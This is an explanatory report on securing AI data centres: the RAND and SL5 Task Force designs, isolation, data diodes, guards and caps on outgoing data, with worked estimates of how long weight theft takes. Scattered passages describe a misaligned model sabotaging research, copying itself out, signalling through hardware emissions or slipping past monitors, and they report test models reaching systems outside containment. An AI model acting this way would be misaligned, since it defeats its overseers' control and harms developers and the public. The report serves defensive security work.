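# Secure data centres for hosting powerful AI: what isolation and access controls can and cannot achieve

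## What a secure AI data centre protects, and from whom

An AI data centre is a facility full of specialised computers that train large AI models or run trained models for customers (called inference). A secure AI data centre is designed to protect the model, the data that customers send to it, and the outside world. The model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Anyone with a copy of that file and suitable chips can run the model.

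Much of the engineering in a secure AI data centre was developed earlier for supercomputing centres, commercial clouds and the rooms where governments handle secrets. The combination of problems is new because the model weights, a file that can cost well over a hundred million dollars to produce, have to be in constant use on behalf of strangers, and the model may act in ways that nobody intended.

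### One request through four zones

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, divides an AI data centre into four zones: access, computing, data storage and management. Suppose a law firm's software sends a contract to be summarised. The request arrives in the access zone, which faces outside networks. There the facility checks who sent it and what that account may do. The request then passes through an AI gateway, which counts the tokens (fragments of words) the customer uses, limits the rate of requests, filters the text for forbidden or sensitive content and routes the request to a suitable server. The gateway can also log the request, which Guo and Tomlinson consider a key first step in detecting abuse.

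The server is in the computing zone, among racks of accelerators. These are chips, such as GPUs, built for neural network arithmetic and joined by fast links so that many of them work as one machine. The weights are held in fast memory packaged with the chips, beside the intermediate results for the contract, and the accelerators often have to reload both to produce a single token of the summary. The weights therefore cannot be locked away while the service runs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for facilities that must withstand attacks by the most capable states, adds that sensitive data has to be unencrypted while a chip computes on it.

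The storage zone holds the models, the training data and any documents the service needs. If the law firm wants the model to consult its earlier contracts, the system fetches them before answering, sometimes from a database outside the facility, which gives data a route across the boundary besides the gateway. The finished summary goes back through the access zone, where the operator can filter and record it too.

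Administrators use the management zone to schedule jobs, configure machines and watch for anomalies. Its network reaches a small control processor on each server's motherboard, which can change firmware and boot settings independently of the operating system. Whoever controls this zone therefore has access below the level at which most software safeguards operate. Guo and Tomlinson's four zones cover only the computing systems, and the two leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the staff and the supply chain to a separate effort.

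### What is at stake

Theft of the weights has had the most attention. In a report on securing weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) argued that they hold the results of everything expensive that goes into a model, namely the data, algorithms and computing time. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas generating a thousand tokens from a finished model was estimated to cost less than half a cent. A thief can also remove the developer's safety training, as Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights.

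Research secrets are harder to guard than model weights because they are smaller. A frontier model takes up terabytes, while a valuable algorithmic idea may, according to Thiergart, be a couple of lines of code. An engineer can memorise it and leave with it. Defences that rely on the size of the weights therefore don't protect these secrets.

Customers put their own data at risk, including patient records, personal data that European law protects, and sensitive government files. Guo and Tomlinson note that an operator can hardly prove that a model has not memorised something confidential.

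A secure data centre also protects the model's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered its weights, poisoned its training data or tampered with the chips that run it. Thiergart expects sabotage to remain a motive even where there is little reason to steal. Two rival countries with equally good models have little to steal from each other, but each could gain a great deal by slowing the other down, especially once AI does much of the research on its successors. Availability, meaning that the service keeps running, is open to cruder attacks. An attacker can flood a model with inputs that need unusually heavy computation, or attack the power and cooling.

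People outside the facility are also at risk, including many who will never use its models. A customer might use a model to launch a cyberattack on them, or a model might target them against its operators' wishes. Thiergart and colleagues state their objectives in the traditional terms of information security, as the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the developer's critical assets, but harm to a bystander need not violate any of these.

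### Who might attack

Outsiders can try to steal a model's weights in many ways. RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories, including unpatched software, stolen passwords, wiretaps, bribery and armed break-in, and reports that attackers have used the vast majority of them in the real world. Strong defences in one category do not make up for a gap in another. Protecting the main copy of the weights does little good if a forgotten copy is stored on a less secure server.

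Employees already have much of the access that an outside thief would need to gain. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Thiergart describes an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design.

Suppliers can do damage before the facility opens. Guo and Tomlinson write that intense demand has concentrated the hardware supply and left less time to check it. They also cite a software case from December 2022, when a malicious component got into the supply chain of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models. The operator of the building is also a possible adversary, at least to everyone whose data passes through the machines it administers.

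Hostile customers are hard to tell from the rest because they too hold valid accounts. One may send huge numbers of ordinary-looking queries and train a cheaper imitation of the model on the answers, which is called distillation. Another may try to break out of the software compartment that separates them from other customers, or to write text that overrides the model's instructions.

The last potential threat is the model itself. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using software tools, are also "insiders" because of their autonomy. Thiergart and colleagues class a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a distinct form of insider threat that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the data centre. In 2026, models under test reached real systems outside the environments meant to contain them. Yet the draft standard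 contains no measures specific to misaligned models. It argues that defences against states overlap substantially with those needed against such a model, and leaves the rest to later revisions.

Three of these possible adversaries are also the parties to every transaction. Guo and Tomlinson call this situation a three-way "Trust Dilemma". The customer needs assurance that its data stays private. The model's owner needs assurance that nobody copies or sabotages the weights, which may be on another firm's machines. The operator of those machines has to protect them from malicious code that either of the others might introduce. Each party would like to inspect the other two while keeping its own affairs private.

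Guo and Tomlinson recommend two measures that are hard to combine. The first is logging customers' queries and the model's answers. The second is confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted and isolated even from the data centre's operator. An operator who cannot see a law firm's contract cannot search it for signs of abuse. The measures are compatible only if the inspection happens inside the protected hardware or the customer accepts whoever reads the log. The customer faces the same problem even when one company both owns the model and runs the data centre.

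### Five levels of protection

Defending a facility against a foreign intelligence service costs more than defending it against an amateur hacker. RAND therefore defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker a system should withstand.

| Level | Attack that the system should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random |
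| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can mount over 100 such operations a year |
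| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first |

RAND expects a system at SL1 to SL4 to "likely" thwart its attackers, but for SL5 it requires only a plausible claim that the system can thwart most operations. Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 adversary as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion and using access that their state has built up over decades.

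RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Its experts agreed closely about the lower levels but hardly at all about the upper ones. Some thought the measures RAND lists for SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the draft standard, guessed in May 2025 that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, but stressed that no public source confirms this.

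The levels also cover fewer threats than their name suggests. RAND's report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It leaves out sabotage, service interruptions and misuse by customers with valid access. Thiergart and colleagues extend SL5 to the integrity and availability of the model and the secrecy of the research around it. But their main use case is a laboratory that automates its own research internally, which differs from a service open to customers. Thiergart listed as an open question whether inference could continue at SL5 at all.

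### What "isolated" can mean

The doubt about serving customers comes from the isolation that SL5 requires. An air gap means that a system has no network connection to the outside. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022), a mailing-list exchange on network security rules, quotes a common definition under which the systems have no physical connection and data crosses between them only by hand. A proposed amendment adds "or wirelessly", since a radio link needs no cable.

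A firewalled network is connected to the outside, and rules govern what may cross the connection. Its protection depends on correct rules and on enforcement software with no exploitable flaw. An air gap removes that software from the boundary, but attacks are still possible, and RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks among its 38 attack vectors. The greater drawback is that an air-gapped model is less useful, because somebody has to carry the law firm's contract to it. RAND assumes that commercial models have to be available online and names this as a limit on how far anyone can isolate them. Some designers seek a compromise, a purpose-built inference facility whose few links to the outside are far narrower than a firewall's.

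Physical isolation puts systems on separate equipment. CSF Tools' *SC-32*, a page that reproduces a NIST security control, lists separate racks, rooms and sites as degrees of physical separation. Logical isolation uses software or encryption to separate systems that share equipment, such as two customers' virtual machines (simulated computers) running on one server. It is cheaper and easier to rearrange, but the separating technology can itself become a high-value target, with its own vulnerabilities, according to NIST guidance that ND-ISAC reproduces. A building may well use both kinds of isolation. For example, an air-gapped network can contain many virtual machines separated only by software.

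### The confinement problem

When the threat is a program already inside, isolation has to keep information from getting out. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a computer could prevent a program from passing a customer's confidential data to anyone else, including the program's owner. He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are files and other records that the program can write and an outsider can later read. Legitimate channels are outputs that the program must produce anyway, such as the bill for its services, in which it could encode a few bits. Covert channels are paths "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the program's effect on how busy the machine is, which another program can observe.

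Later writers classified channels differently. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, on an early time-sharing system, counts some storage channels as covert, and "covert channel" now commonly means any path that carries information without having been designed to.

Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. He rejected it as impractical because even routine operating system services can leak. Instead, he proposed that the customer fix in advance everything the program feeds into its legitimate and covert channels, and that the operating system enforce this, slowing the program down if necessary. Adding noise is not enough, because a suitable code can still carry a message, perhaps very slowly, through any effect an observer can measure, however faint. Since full enforcement could be burdensome, Lampson suggested limiting the channel's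 capacity where some leakage is tolerable. Steven Lipner agreed about the burden in a 1975 reply. According to a summary of that reply in Purdue University lecture slides, closing storage and legitimate channels adds little overhead, while closing covert ones carries "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

These rules are hard to apply to an AI service. Lampson required a confined program to keep no memory between calls, and a service that remembers a customer's earlier conversations does not meet this requirement. Its legitimate channel also carries far more information than a bill, because the service has to send customers its answers. A limit on outgoing data can make it impractically slow to copy out terabytes of weights, but a short secret can still fit in an ordinary reply.

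### A secure host and a safe model

Lampson also noted that a program can harm its customer without leaking anything, because it "may not perform as advertised". He saw no general technical solution to this short of certifying the program itself. AI data centres have the same limitation. Their locks, encrypted memory and software checks can establish that the weights are the ones the developer approved and that no outsider has read or altered them. But if the approved model deceives its users or helps one of them plan an attack, the data centre will still protect and run it.

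Some controls serve both purposes. A hard limit on outgoing data slows the removal of weights whether a spy or the model starts the transfer. The purposes differ when the harm is in the output itself. A harmful answer to an authorised customer leaves by the approved route, as does a subtly wrong piece of research that the developer's own staff asked for. Lampson found it somewhat reassuring that bad output leaves evidence, which the customer can use to claim restitution, but this helps less when the customer cannot judge the output. Thiergart warns that covert sabotage of AI systems can be very hard to detect and may have only a gradual effect at first. She also holds that no specification could contain a superintelligent model indefinitely, but argues for strong containment because it would give people time to find better solutions.

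## Two designs for a purpose-built facility

In 2026, two groups published designs for facilities intended to reach SL5. In March, the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, chip suppliers and data centre operators, released the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. It describes a private network on which an AI laboratory can train models and do research. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed a facility that would only run a finished model.

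Both designs keep the weights in an isolated core with very few ways in or out. They differ in what surrounds the core, and therefore in who can use the model.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

A developer would train its model elsewhere and bring the finished weights to RAND's secure inference data centre (SIDC). Leaving out training removes much of the difficulty of securing the facility. Training takes in huge amounts of outside data, and engineers keep changing its software, but a finished model can answer questions for months on the same machines with the same code.

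RAND wants the SIDC to protect the confidentiality and integrity of the weights, the algorithms and the inference data (users' requests and the model's answers), but does not list availability as a goal.

Designers first divide the computers into partitions and decide in advance which partitions may exchange data. An intruder who takes over the machines that receive requests then still has to break into the machines that hold the weights. RAND adds data diodes, which physically let data pass in only one direction, so a link for incoming data cannot carry any out.

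Some partitions still have to exchange messages, and an attacker would look next at the rules for these exchanges. Someone who controls one partition could send another a message that is too long or out of order, hoping that the receiving software mishandles it. RAND therefore calls for formally verified protocols between partitions, or "cross-realm" protocols. Formal verification means specifying mathematically what a protocol must do and then proving that the design always does it. Such a proof can cover every possible sequence of messages, which testing cannot, but it applies only to the requirements in the specification.

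RAND calls its design method "concept-to-circuit". The designers begin with the purpose of the facility and work down to the circuits, including only the features that this purpose requires. An ordinary server also has software for remote administration, automatic updates and dozens of devices that nobody will plug in, and an attacker can search all of it for flaws. A purpose-built machine can do without this software. The smaller design also makes it easier to apply formal methods to the most critical components.

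RAND accepts that SIDCs won't suit most customers, because connectivity is limited, the software is fixed and few people may enter. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments.

### Five decisions behind the design

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes how engineers can arrive at a design of this kind. Steve Comer works at RAND, and William Young is a consultant. Their slides, from March 2026, never use the name SIDC, but they very probably describe the same project, because they address the same adversary and their choices match the constraints that RAND published five months later. However, Comer and Young chose "no networking", whereas RAND allows limited connectivity and one-way links. They may have meant no ordinary two-way network, or the design may have changed between March and August.

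Comer and Young adapted a safety engineering method called STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), in which engineers first agree on which losses they cannot accept and then work out how to constrain the system to prevent them. The more usual approach is to list threats and add a technical control for each. For example, an engineer who starts from losses can ask whether the facility needs remote administration at all, rather than only who might break in that way and how to stop them. Comer and Young drew up a generic architecture, pruned it aggressively, defined how the remaining parts must behave, and repeated the process.

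The service is designed to tolerate delays and run only intermittently. Users who can wait need no live connection to the model, and the operator can shut the machines down whenever something looks wrong.

The software is never updated. This prevents attackers from using malicious updates, which are a good way into an otherwise well-defended system, but it also means flaws are never patched, so an attacker who finds one can rely on it remaining. Leaving software unchanged makes sense only if it is small enough for engineers to check thoroughly beforehand and attackers have almost no way to reach it.

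The design is custom and special-purpose, as in RAND's concept-to-circuit method. It restricts physical inputs because a replacement disk or power supply can contain a hidden device. Few people work on site, so a foreign intelligence service has fewer targets to bribe or threaten.

These decisions support one another. If interruptions are acceptable, a failed machine can stay switched off for a while, so fewer spare parts and technicians have to enter the facility. Fixed software needs fewer administrators. A customer who insisted on continuous service would make all the other restrictions harder to maintain.

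This makes emergency response a surprising use for RAND to recommend, because people dealing with an earthquake or a failing power grid need answers quickly and at unpredictable times. The delays might be only minutes, and some emergency work is planning done well in advance, but an intermittent service still seems better suited to intelligence analysis than to an emergency.

Comer and Young compare the data centre to a factory. The comparison fits because a factory can take in materials at one door and send out products at another without letting customers walk around inside.

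### The SL5 network and its weight enclaves

A laboratory could hardly do research in such a factory, because researchers change their software every day. Thiergart and colleagues propose two layers of isolation for a laboratory that is close to fully automating AI research.

The outer layer is the SL5 network, which has no connection to any outside network. It can span several data centres and offices, even in different cities, joined by encrypted links. Traffic on each link must pass through at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data. This air gap is weaker than that of a single building with no cables leading out, because the links run long distances beyond the laboratory's walls. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can secure such links against the most capable states.

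The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, isolated networks that hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them for training, fine-tuning, inference and research into the model's inner workings. This would be a large change from recent practice. Thiergart mentioned in 2025 that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' laptops.

Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave per second, and larger transfers have to be carried by hand on encrypted storage devices. The draft calls the enclaves "air-gapped", but they aren't by the usual definition, because staff and software elsewhere on the SL5 network can send requests to the models inside over a very limited connection.

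Data centres that train one model together normally have to exchange large updates over a network. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rule about transfers may make this infeasible. They speculate that a different form of training could work, in which storage devices carry the updates between sites once a day.

Inside an enclave, machines run only code that the laboratory has tested, approved and cryptographically signed. The draft bans interactive coding environments, so nobody can try out new code at a terminal there. A signature shows only that somebody with authority approved the code, so the protection depends on how well the code was reviewed. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an intruder might combine approved operations, each harmless alone, to get data out.

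The rest of the SL5 network is much less restricted. Researchers can experiment with new code there, and AI models can write and run experiments without a full human review, as long as the experiments run in confined machines with limited privileges. Most of the laboratory's daily work would probably happen in this middle area, inside the air gap but outside the enclaves.

Version 0.1 is far from complete. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and the organisation's capabilities, and leaves most ordinary security controls to existing government baselines. It gives no figure for the limit on outgoing data and does not settle whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

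### A request and its answer

Suppose an emergency agency wants an SIDC to summarise several hundred damage reports. RAND's elements could fit together in several ways. In a simple arrangement, one partition would receive requests, another would run the model and a third would send answers.

The agency's software puts the reports and the question into one message in a fixed format. The message has to include everything the model will need, because the model has no networking and cannot look anything up. It passes through a diode into the receiving partition, which checks the sender and the format. Nothing can travel back through the diode, so the agency gets no confirmation over this link. The request then crosses to the model's partition by a verified protocol, perhaps after waiting in a queue. The model writes its summary, which passes to the sending partition and leaves through a second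 diode.

An attacker who has taken over the agency's computers can submit requests and read the answers. The main benefit of this arrangement is that the attacker has no live, two-way connection through which to explore the facility's machines. The arrangement does not help if a request contains text that manipulates the model, or if an answer contains something the agency should not have.

The arrangement also rules out much of what people now do with AI. Every turn of a conversation has to make the whole trip. An AI agent that tests software or searches databases may need hundreds of exchanges with other systems, so it could do this work only if those systems were inside the facility from the start.

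The typical user of the SL5 network is one of the laboratory's own researchers, working in a hardened, windowless room because every terminal has to be in one. According to the draft, anyone in such a room who lacks the highest of five clearances needs an escort at all times. That would be a heavy burden if it applied to most of the research staff.

The researcher's question travels to the data centre, over an encrypted link if necessary, and an interface at the boundary of a weight enclave accepts it. The model runs inside the enclave on signed code, and its answer has to fit within the limit on outgoing data. To save capacity, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's "thinking tokens", the text in which it works through a problem before answering. They do not discuss how this would affect monitoring. The same text can help a monitor notice that a model is planning something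 it should not, so a laboratory that removes it would have to do this monitoring inside the enclave.

If the researcher asked for an experiment, the model's code would run in a confined machine outside the enclave. Alternatively, the model could send out only a high-level plan and leave the details to a less capable model on the wider network.

### What happens to outside customers

A law firm that wants a contract summarised cannot connect to the SL5 network. NIST's catalogue of security controls includes one on separating an organisation's publicly accessible components from its internal network. Thiergart and colleagues mark it "not applicable" because the SL5 network has no publicly accessible components.

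The contract could enter as external data. All such data first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors search it for anything that might compromise a model, including poisoned training data and prompts designed to override its safeguards. Suspicious material goes into quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that even the best available detectors are inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

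The draft does not describe a corresponding route for sending the summary back to the law firm. An employee could presumably carry it out of the facility on a storage device, but no company could run a commercial service that way.

A developer would therefore have to serve its customers from somewhere else. The draft partly allows for this because it covers only models above capability thresholds that each organisation sets for itself, so weaker models can stay in ordinary commercial data centres. But if a developer sells access to its best model, a second copy of the weights must be on machines outside the SL5 network, and a thief would target that copy instead.

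Thiergart and colleagues expect this problem to shrink because, they argue, the economic value of the most advanced models will come increasingly from automated research inside the laboratory rather than from customers. They cite statements by OpenAI and Anthropic about automating AI research, which give this some support. But a developer with paying customers would still lose revenue by withdrawing its best model from the market, so it would have a strong incentive to set its thresholds high.

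An SIDC serves a small number of people outside the facility. It could suit an intelligence agency that sends a batch of documents and waits for the results. The law firm might also be able to use it if it could tolerate the delay, but RAND does not recommend the design for general commercial use. Neither group has designed an SL5 version of the services the public uses today.

### A misaligned model on the inside

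The SL5 draft lists misaligned models as a threat but has no measures specific to them, relying instead on its defences against states. Those defences do also apply when a model tries to get its weights out. Thiergart and colleagues give, as one reason for putting the machines in shielded racks, that an advanced model might communicate secretly by varying the electromagnetic emissions of its hardware.

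There is much less overlap in the measures against human insiders. The laboratory can interview an employee's references and require the employee to report foreign contacts, but these checks have no obvious equivalent for a model. Similarly, the incoming screening looks for attacks in data from outside, so it does not cover the output a misaligned model produces inside.

Sabotage is the harder problem because a model could spoil a laboratory's research without crossing any boundary. In a laboratory that automates its research, models write experiments that run without full human review, and the results shape the next model. The confined machines might limit the damage a model's code does to other systems, but they cannot show that the model has not manipulated an experiment's results. The draft also mentions malicious inputs that target AI systems used to review code. If a laboratory relies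 on such systems before it signs code for an enclave, a misaligned reviewer could approve code it should reject.

A model in an SIDC runs on fixed software, has no access to other networks, and can affect the outside world mainly through its answers. These tighter limits make the SIDC the more promising of the two designs for containing a model, although RAND presents it as a defence against hostile states. An SIDC would do little to prevent a model from giving an intelligence agency a subtly misleading analysis.

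### Why the two groups disagree

RAND says that SIDCs can be implemented today with proven technologies, while the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. The timelines differ partly because the Task Force wants to protect training and research as well as inference, across several sites and with many more people involved. The table compares the decisions in Comer and Young's slides with the corresponding parts of the Task Force's draft.

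| Issue | Purpose-built inference facility | SL5 network |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Delays and interruptions are acceptable | Availability is a security objective |
| Software | Fixed | Signed code in the enclaves, rapid changes elsewhere |
| Connections | No networking (one-way links in RAND's version) | None to the outside; encrypted links between the laboratory's own sites |
| Design | Custom and special-purpose | Existing security controls with additions; custom components where supply-chain risk is unacceptable |
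| Physical inputs | Restricted | Checks on suppliers and hardware; encrypted storage devices for large transfers |
| People on site | As few as possible | Researchers and operators in secure areas, with two authorised people always present |

The dates also refer to different things. RAND recommends starting work on detailed designs and prototypes now. It claims that the necessary technologies exist, which is far from having a finished facility. The Task Force's date is for having SL5 available as an option, which a laboratory could activate within six months of deciding to do so. A full-scale SIDC might not open much before 2028 either.

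In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible, assuming that commercial models have to be available online. Its position has since changed, probably in large part because the SIDC gives up most of that availability. SL5 looks achievable sooner if the customer accepts a slow and rigid service.

The Task Force has less freedom to simplify. Its laboratories need accelerators with new security features, which chip makers have to include before they finalise a design. It is also under time pressure. OpenAI has said that it expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and the Institute for Security and Technology, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, thinks such automation will probably arrive before SL5 on the present course.

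The disagreement is about method as well as dates. Comer and Young conclude that the approach of "general purpose + controls" has "limited upside". Their reasoning is presumably that a general-purpose system has many features, and its defenders have to protect all of them, while an attacker needs only one that they overlooked. The controls are also software or hardware that can have flaws. The task is also very large, since leading AI laboratories can have codebases of up to billions of lines, according to Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a US national programme.

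*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, takes the custom approach further. It recommends developing a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computation on them. The module, which is still a proposal, would have no general-purpose software layers and would expose only a minimal interface for requests. The agenda's reason is that existing protections on conventional processors were not built for sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries.

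Thiergart and colleagues instead wrote their draft as an overlay on NIST's catalogue, taking existing controls and adding requirements or filling in values. They say they chose this format because organisations with high security needs already use the catalogue and have tested it, and because a company that has implemented the controls can see at once what SL5 would add.

Existing standards leave gaps. The Foundation for American Innovation found in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* that the most commonly used ones were not designed for AI training. This is a good reason to extend them, as the Task Force is doing. The finding doesn't show whether an extended catalogue could ever be enough against the strongest states, and Comer and Young doubt that it could.

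The two designs are most alike in the systems closest to the model weights. The Task Force wants enclaves to contain only the minimal necessary software, and its draft provides for custom development of critical components when the supply chain is too risky. An inference enclave built this way would have much in common with an SIDC. The designs differ mainly outside the enclave, where a laboratory's staff need to write new code and run experiments.

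The custom approach seems stronger for a facility that only uses models to answer questions, because an attacker cannot exploit features that have been left out. There is still little public evidence for it. Comer and Young's remark about limited upside is a single line on a slide, and RAND is still calling for prototypes. A facility with fixed software is not a realistic alternative for a laboratory that builds new models, so the Task Force has to either make a more complicated system secure or accept that research at SL5 will be much slower.

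### Programmes to build secure facilities

Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, doubts that companies will build such facilities on their own. A company bears only part of the harm if someone compromises its models, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. Nevo writes that no existing facility or security plan would let anyone make full use of the most advanced AI systems while defending them against top-priority operations by the most capable states.

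The proposed programme would begin with a feasibility study, including a survey of existing sites that might be converted. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would then support small pilot facilities for inference but not pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. These pilots would test the technology while serving government users. They could also host a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered only after training that it needed the highest protection. An SIDC would fit this role well. Full-scale facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would operate them.

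In Europe, getting permission to build a data centre can take longer than building it. *Special Compute Zones*, from the Centre for Future Generations, reports that permits often take more than 48 months and proposes designated zones where the limit would be 180 days. Data centres in these zones would meet one of three security tiers. Tier A would cover most commercial uses, Tier B more sensitive work such as training large models, and Tier C critical national and European security uses. Tier C would include security measures in the hardware and staff vetting by intelligence agencies. The proposal covers planning and regulation, so the builders of a Tier C facility would still have to choose an architecture.

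## One-way links and limits on outgoing data

Any architecture has to let customers' questions in and the model's answers out. RAND's design restricts these routes with one-way links, and the SL5 draft limits how much data can leave its weight enclaves per second. A facility can use both, and neither depends on anyone noticing an attack.

### Data diodes

A typical data diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light detector at the other. The receiving side has no light source and no fibre runs back, so nothing on that side can send any data over the link. Unlike a firewall, the diode itself has no software for an attacker to exploit, and reversing it takes physical access and new parts.

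Ordinary network software doesn't work over such a link. A computer that downloads a file keeps confirming what it has received, and the sender repeats whatever is missing. A diode blocks these confirmations, so engineers either send everything several times or add redundant data that the receiver can use to repair errors. They also put a computer at each end to translate between the diode and normal network protocols.

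Military networks can use diodes to move data from a less secret network to a more secret one. *vCDS* (Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues) describes a design for exchanging data between such networks that follows a standard set of rules, the Bell-LaPadula model. A user or program can read data only at or below its own level of secrecy and create data only at or above it, so the rules don't permit secrets to move to a lower level.

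An AI service has to send answers from the machines that hold the weights, which are the most sensitive in the building, to customers outside. A single diode pointing inwards would keep the weights in, but it would also block the answers, so the service needs a second diode pointing outwards.

Two diodes in opposite directions form a loop, so they no longer guarantee that secrets stay inside. An attacker could send a malicious request in through one diode and receive stolen data through the other. The pair is still better than an ordinary cable because it denies outsiders a live session and gives each direction its own hardware, so the operator can set different rules for each. The inward link can be fast, because customers may need to send long documents and no weights can leave that way. The outward link can be slow, and the operator can inspect everything that crosses it.

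### Guards that check each message

A cross-domain guard does the inspection. Daughety and colleagues use the term for a trusted application that analyses a message's content and decides whether it complies with the security policy. A guard may delete a message, modify it or check that nobody has altered it. The strictest kind compares each message with a fixed format and discards anything that doesn't fit.

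A guard can accept only plain-text requests from known senders, up to a maximum length, so that malformed messages never reach the more complicated software behind it. It can also release an answer only if it matches a request, so that a compromised server cannot send data unprompted.

A guard protects better against hidden data when the format is narrower. Suppose a law firm asks which of the forty clauses in a contract conflict with an earlier one. If the format is forty yes-or-no fields, the answer can carry at most forty bits, whereas a written summary of the contract can carry thousands. The guard can check that the summary is text of an acceptable length, but not whether its wording also encodes something else.

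A guard is also software that has to read whatever an attacker sends it. Daughety and colleagues complain that existing products run on foundations that nobody has formally verified, and that outsiders cannot check the specifications or test results. US defence and intelligence agencies manage most of the products and standards, which makes guards expensive and hard for a commercial developer to obtain. Daughety and colleagues propose running the guard on seL4, a small operating system core with mathematically proven security properties. This should make it much harder for an intruder to get around the guard, but the proof does not cover the guard's own rules.

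### A limit that does not depend on detection

The SL5 draft's hardware cap on data leaving each weight enclave limits how much free text can get out. Thiergart and colleagues want organisations to monitor traffic for hidden messages and unusual patterns, but they want the cap to prevent the theft of weights "even if attempts go undetected". Guo and Tomlinson also mention rate limits on incoming and outgoing gateways as an option for high-security AI data centres. A limit in a gateway's software would be weaker than one in hardware, because an attacker who took over the gateway could raise it.

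The draft explicitly assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Where this is false, Thiergart and colleagues require other controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) traces the idea of exploiting this size difference to a 2024 proposal by Greenblatt. Because of the same difference, the think tank IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*.

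To keep the cap low, an operator has to reduce the data that needs to leave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest placing inside the enclave the systems that exchange large volumes of data with the model, and combining results there before sending them out.

The cap on outgoing data also has to cover every route. IAPS distinguishes the main network from the management network, and an attacker could use either to remove weights. A slow link for customers achieves little if administrators have a fast one. Capping each facility separately also helps little if many facilities hold the same model, because a thief who controlled ten of them could take a tenth of the weights from each and finish in a tenth of the time.

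In May 2025, Anthropic announced preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth as part of a wider set of protections. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) discusses these limits among the defences against theft of model weights. Anthropic said that unusual bandwidth use could reveal an attempted theft, which its systems could then block, and that it expected to tighten the limits over time. The limits therefore relied partly on detection, unlike the hard cap in the SL5 draft. Anthropic has not published a figure for them, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take.

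### How long a theft would take

The time needed to remove a complete copy of the weights is

T = 8S / (c × f × r)

where S is the size of the weights in bytes, c is the factor by which the thief can compress them, f is the share of outgoing bits that the thief controls, and r is the cap in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits.

If outgoing data is capped at 1 megabit per second, stealing a model with 1 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each, takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. This assumes that the thief controls all the outgoing data and does not compress the weights. If the thief controls only 1% of the outgoing data, the theft takes about 25 years.

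Compressing the weights shortens these times. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites preliminary work from 2024 which found that compression to about one bit per parameter is likely feasible. Compression this heavy damages a model, but the work assumed that thieves could retrain it afterwards. For weights stored at one byte per parameter, compression to one bit gives c = 8.

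| Share of outgoing bits the thief controls | Weights not compressed | Weights compressed eightfold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93 days | 12 days |
| 1% | 25 years | 3 years |
| 0.5% | 51 years | 6 years |

An attacker who took complete control of a busy link would struggle to go unnoticed, because customers would stop getting useful answers. But if customers use only a third of the link at night, the attacker could fill the other two thirds without disturbing anyone. The operator should therefore set the cap on outgoing data close to what the service needs and track what it sends, as Thiergart and colleagues recommend.

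How much the cap must slow a theft depends on the attacker and on how long the model stays useful. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues point out that a leak lasting days or weeks gives security staff a chance to intervene, while one lasting months or years may leave the thief with a model that has lost its value. An SL5 adversary is prepared to work for years, so even 93 days would be a modest obstacle. The cap gives strong protection only if the thief controls only a small share of the outgoing data.

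### Which services fit under a cap

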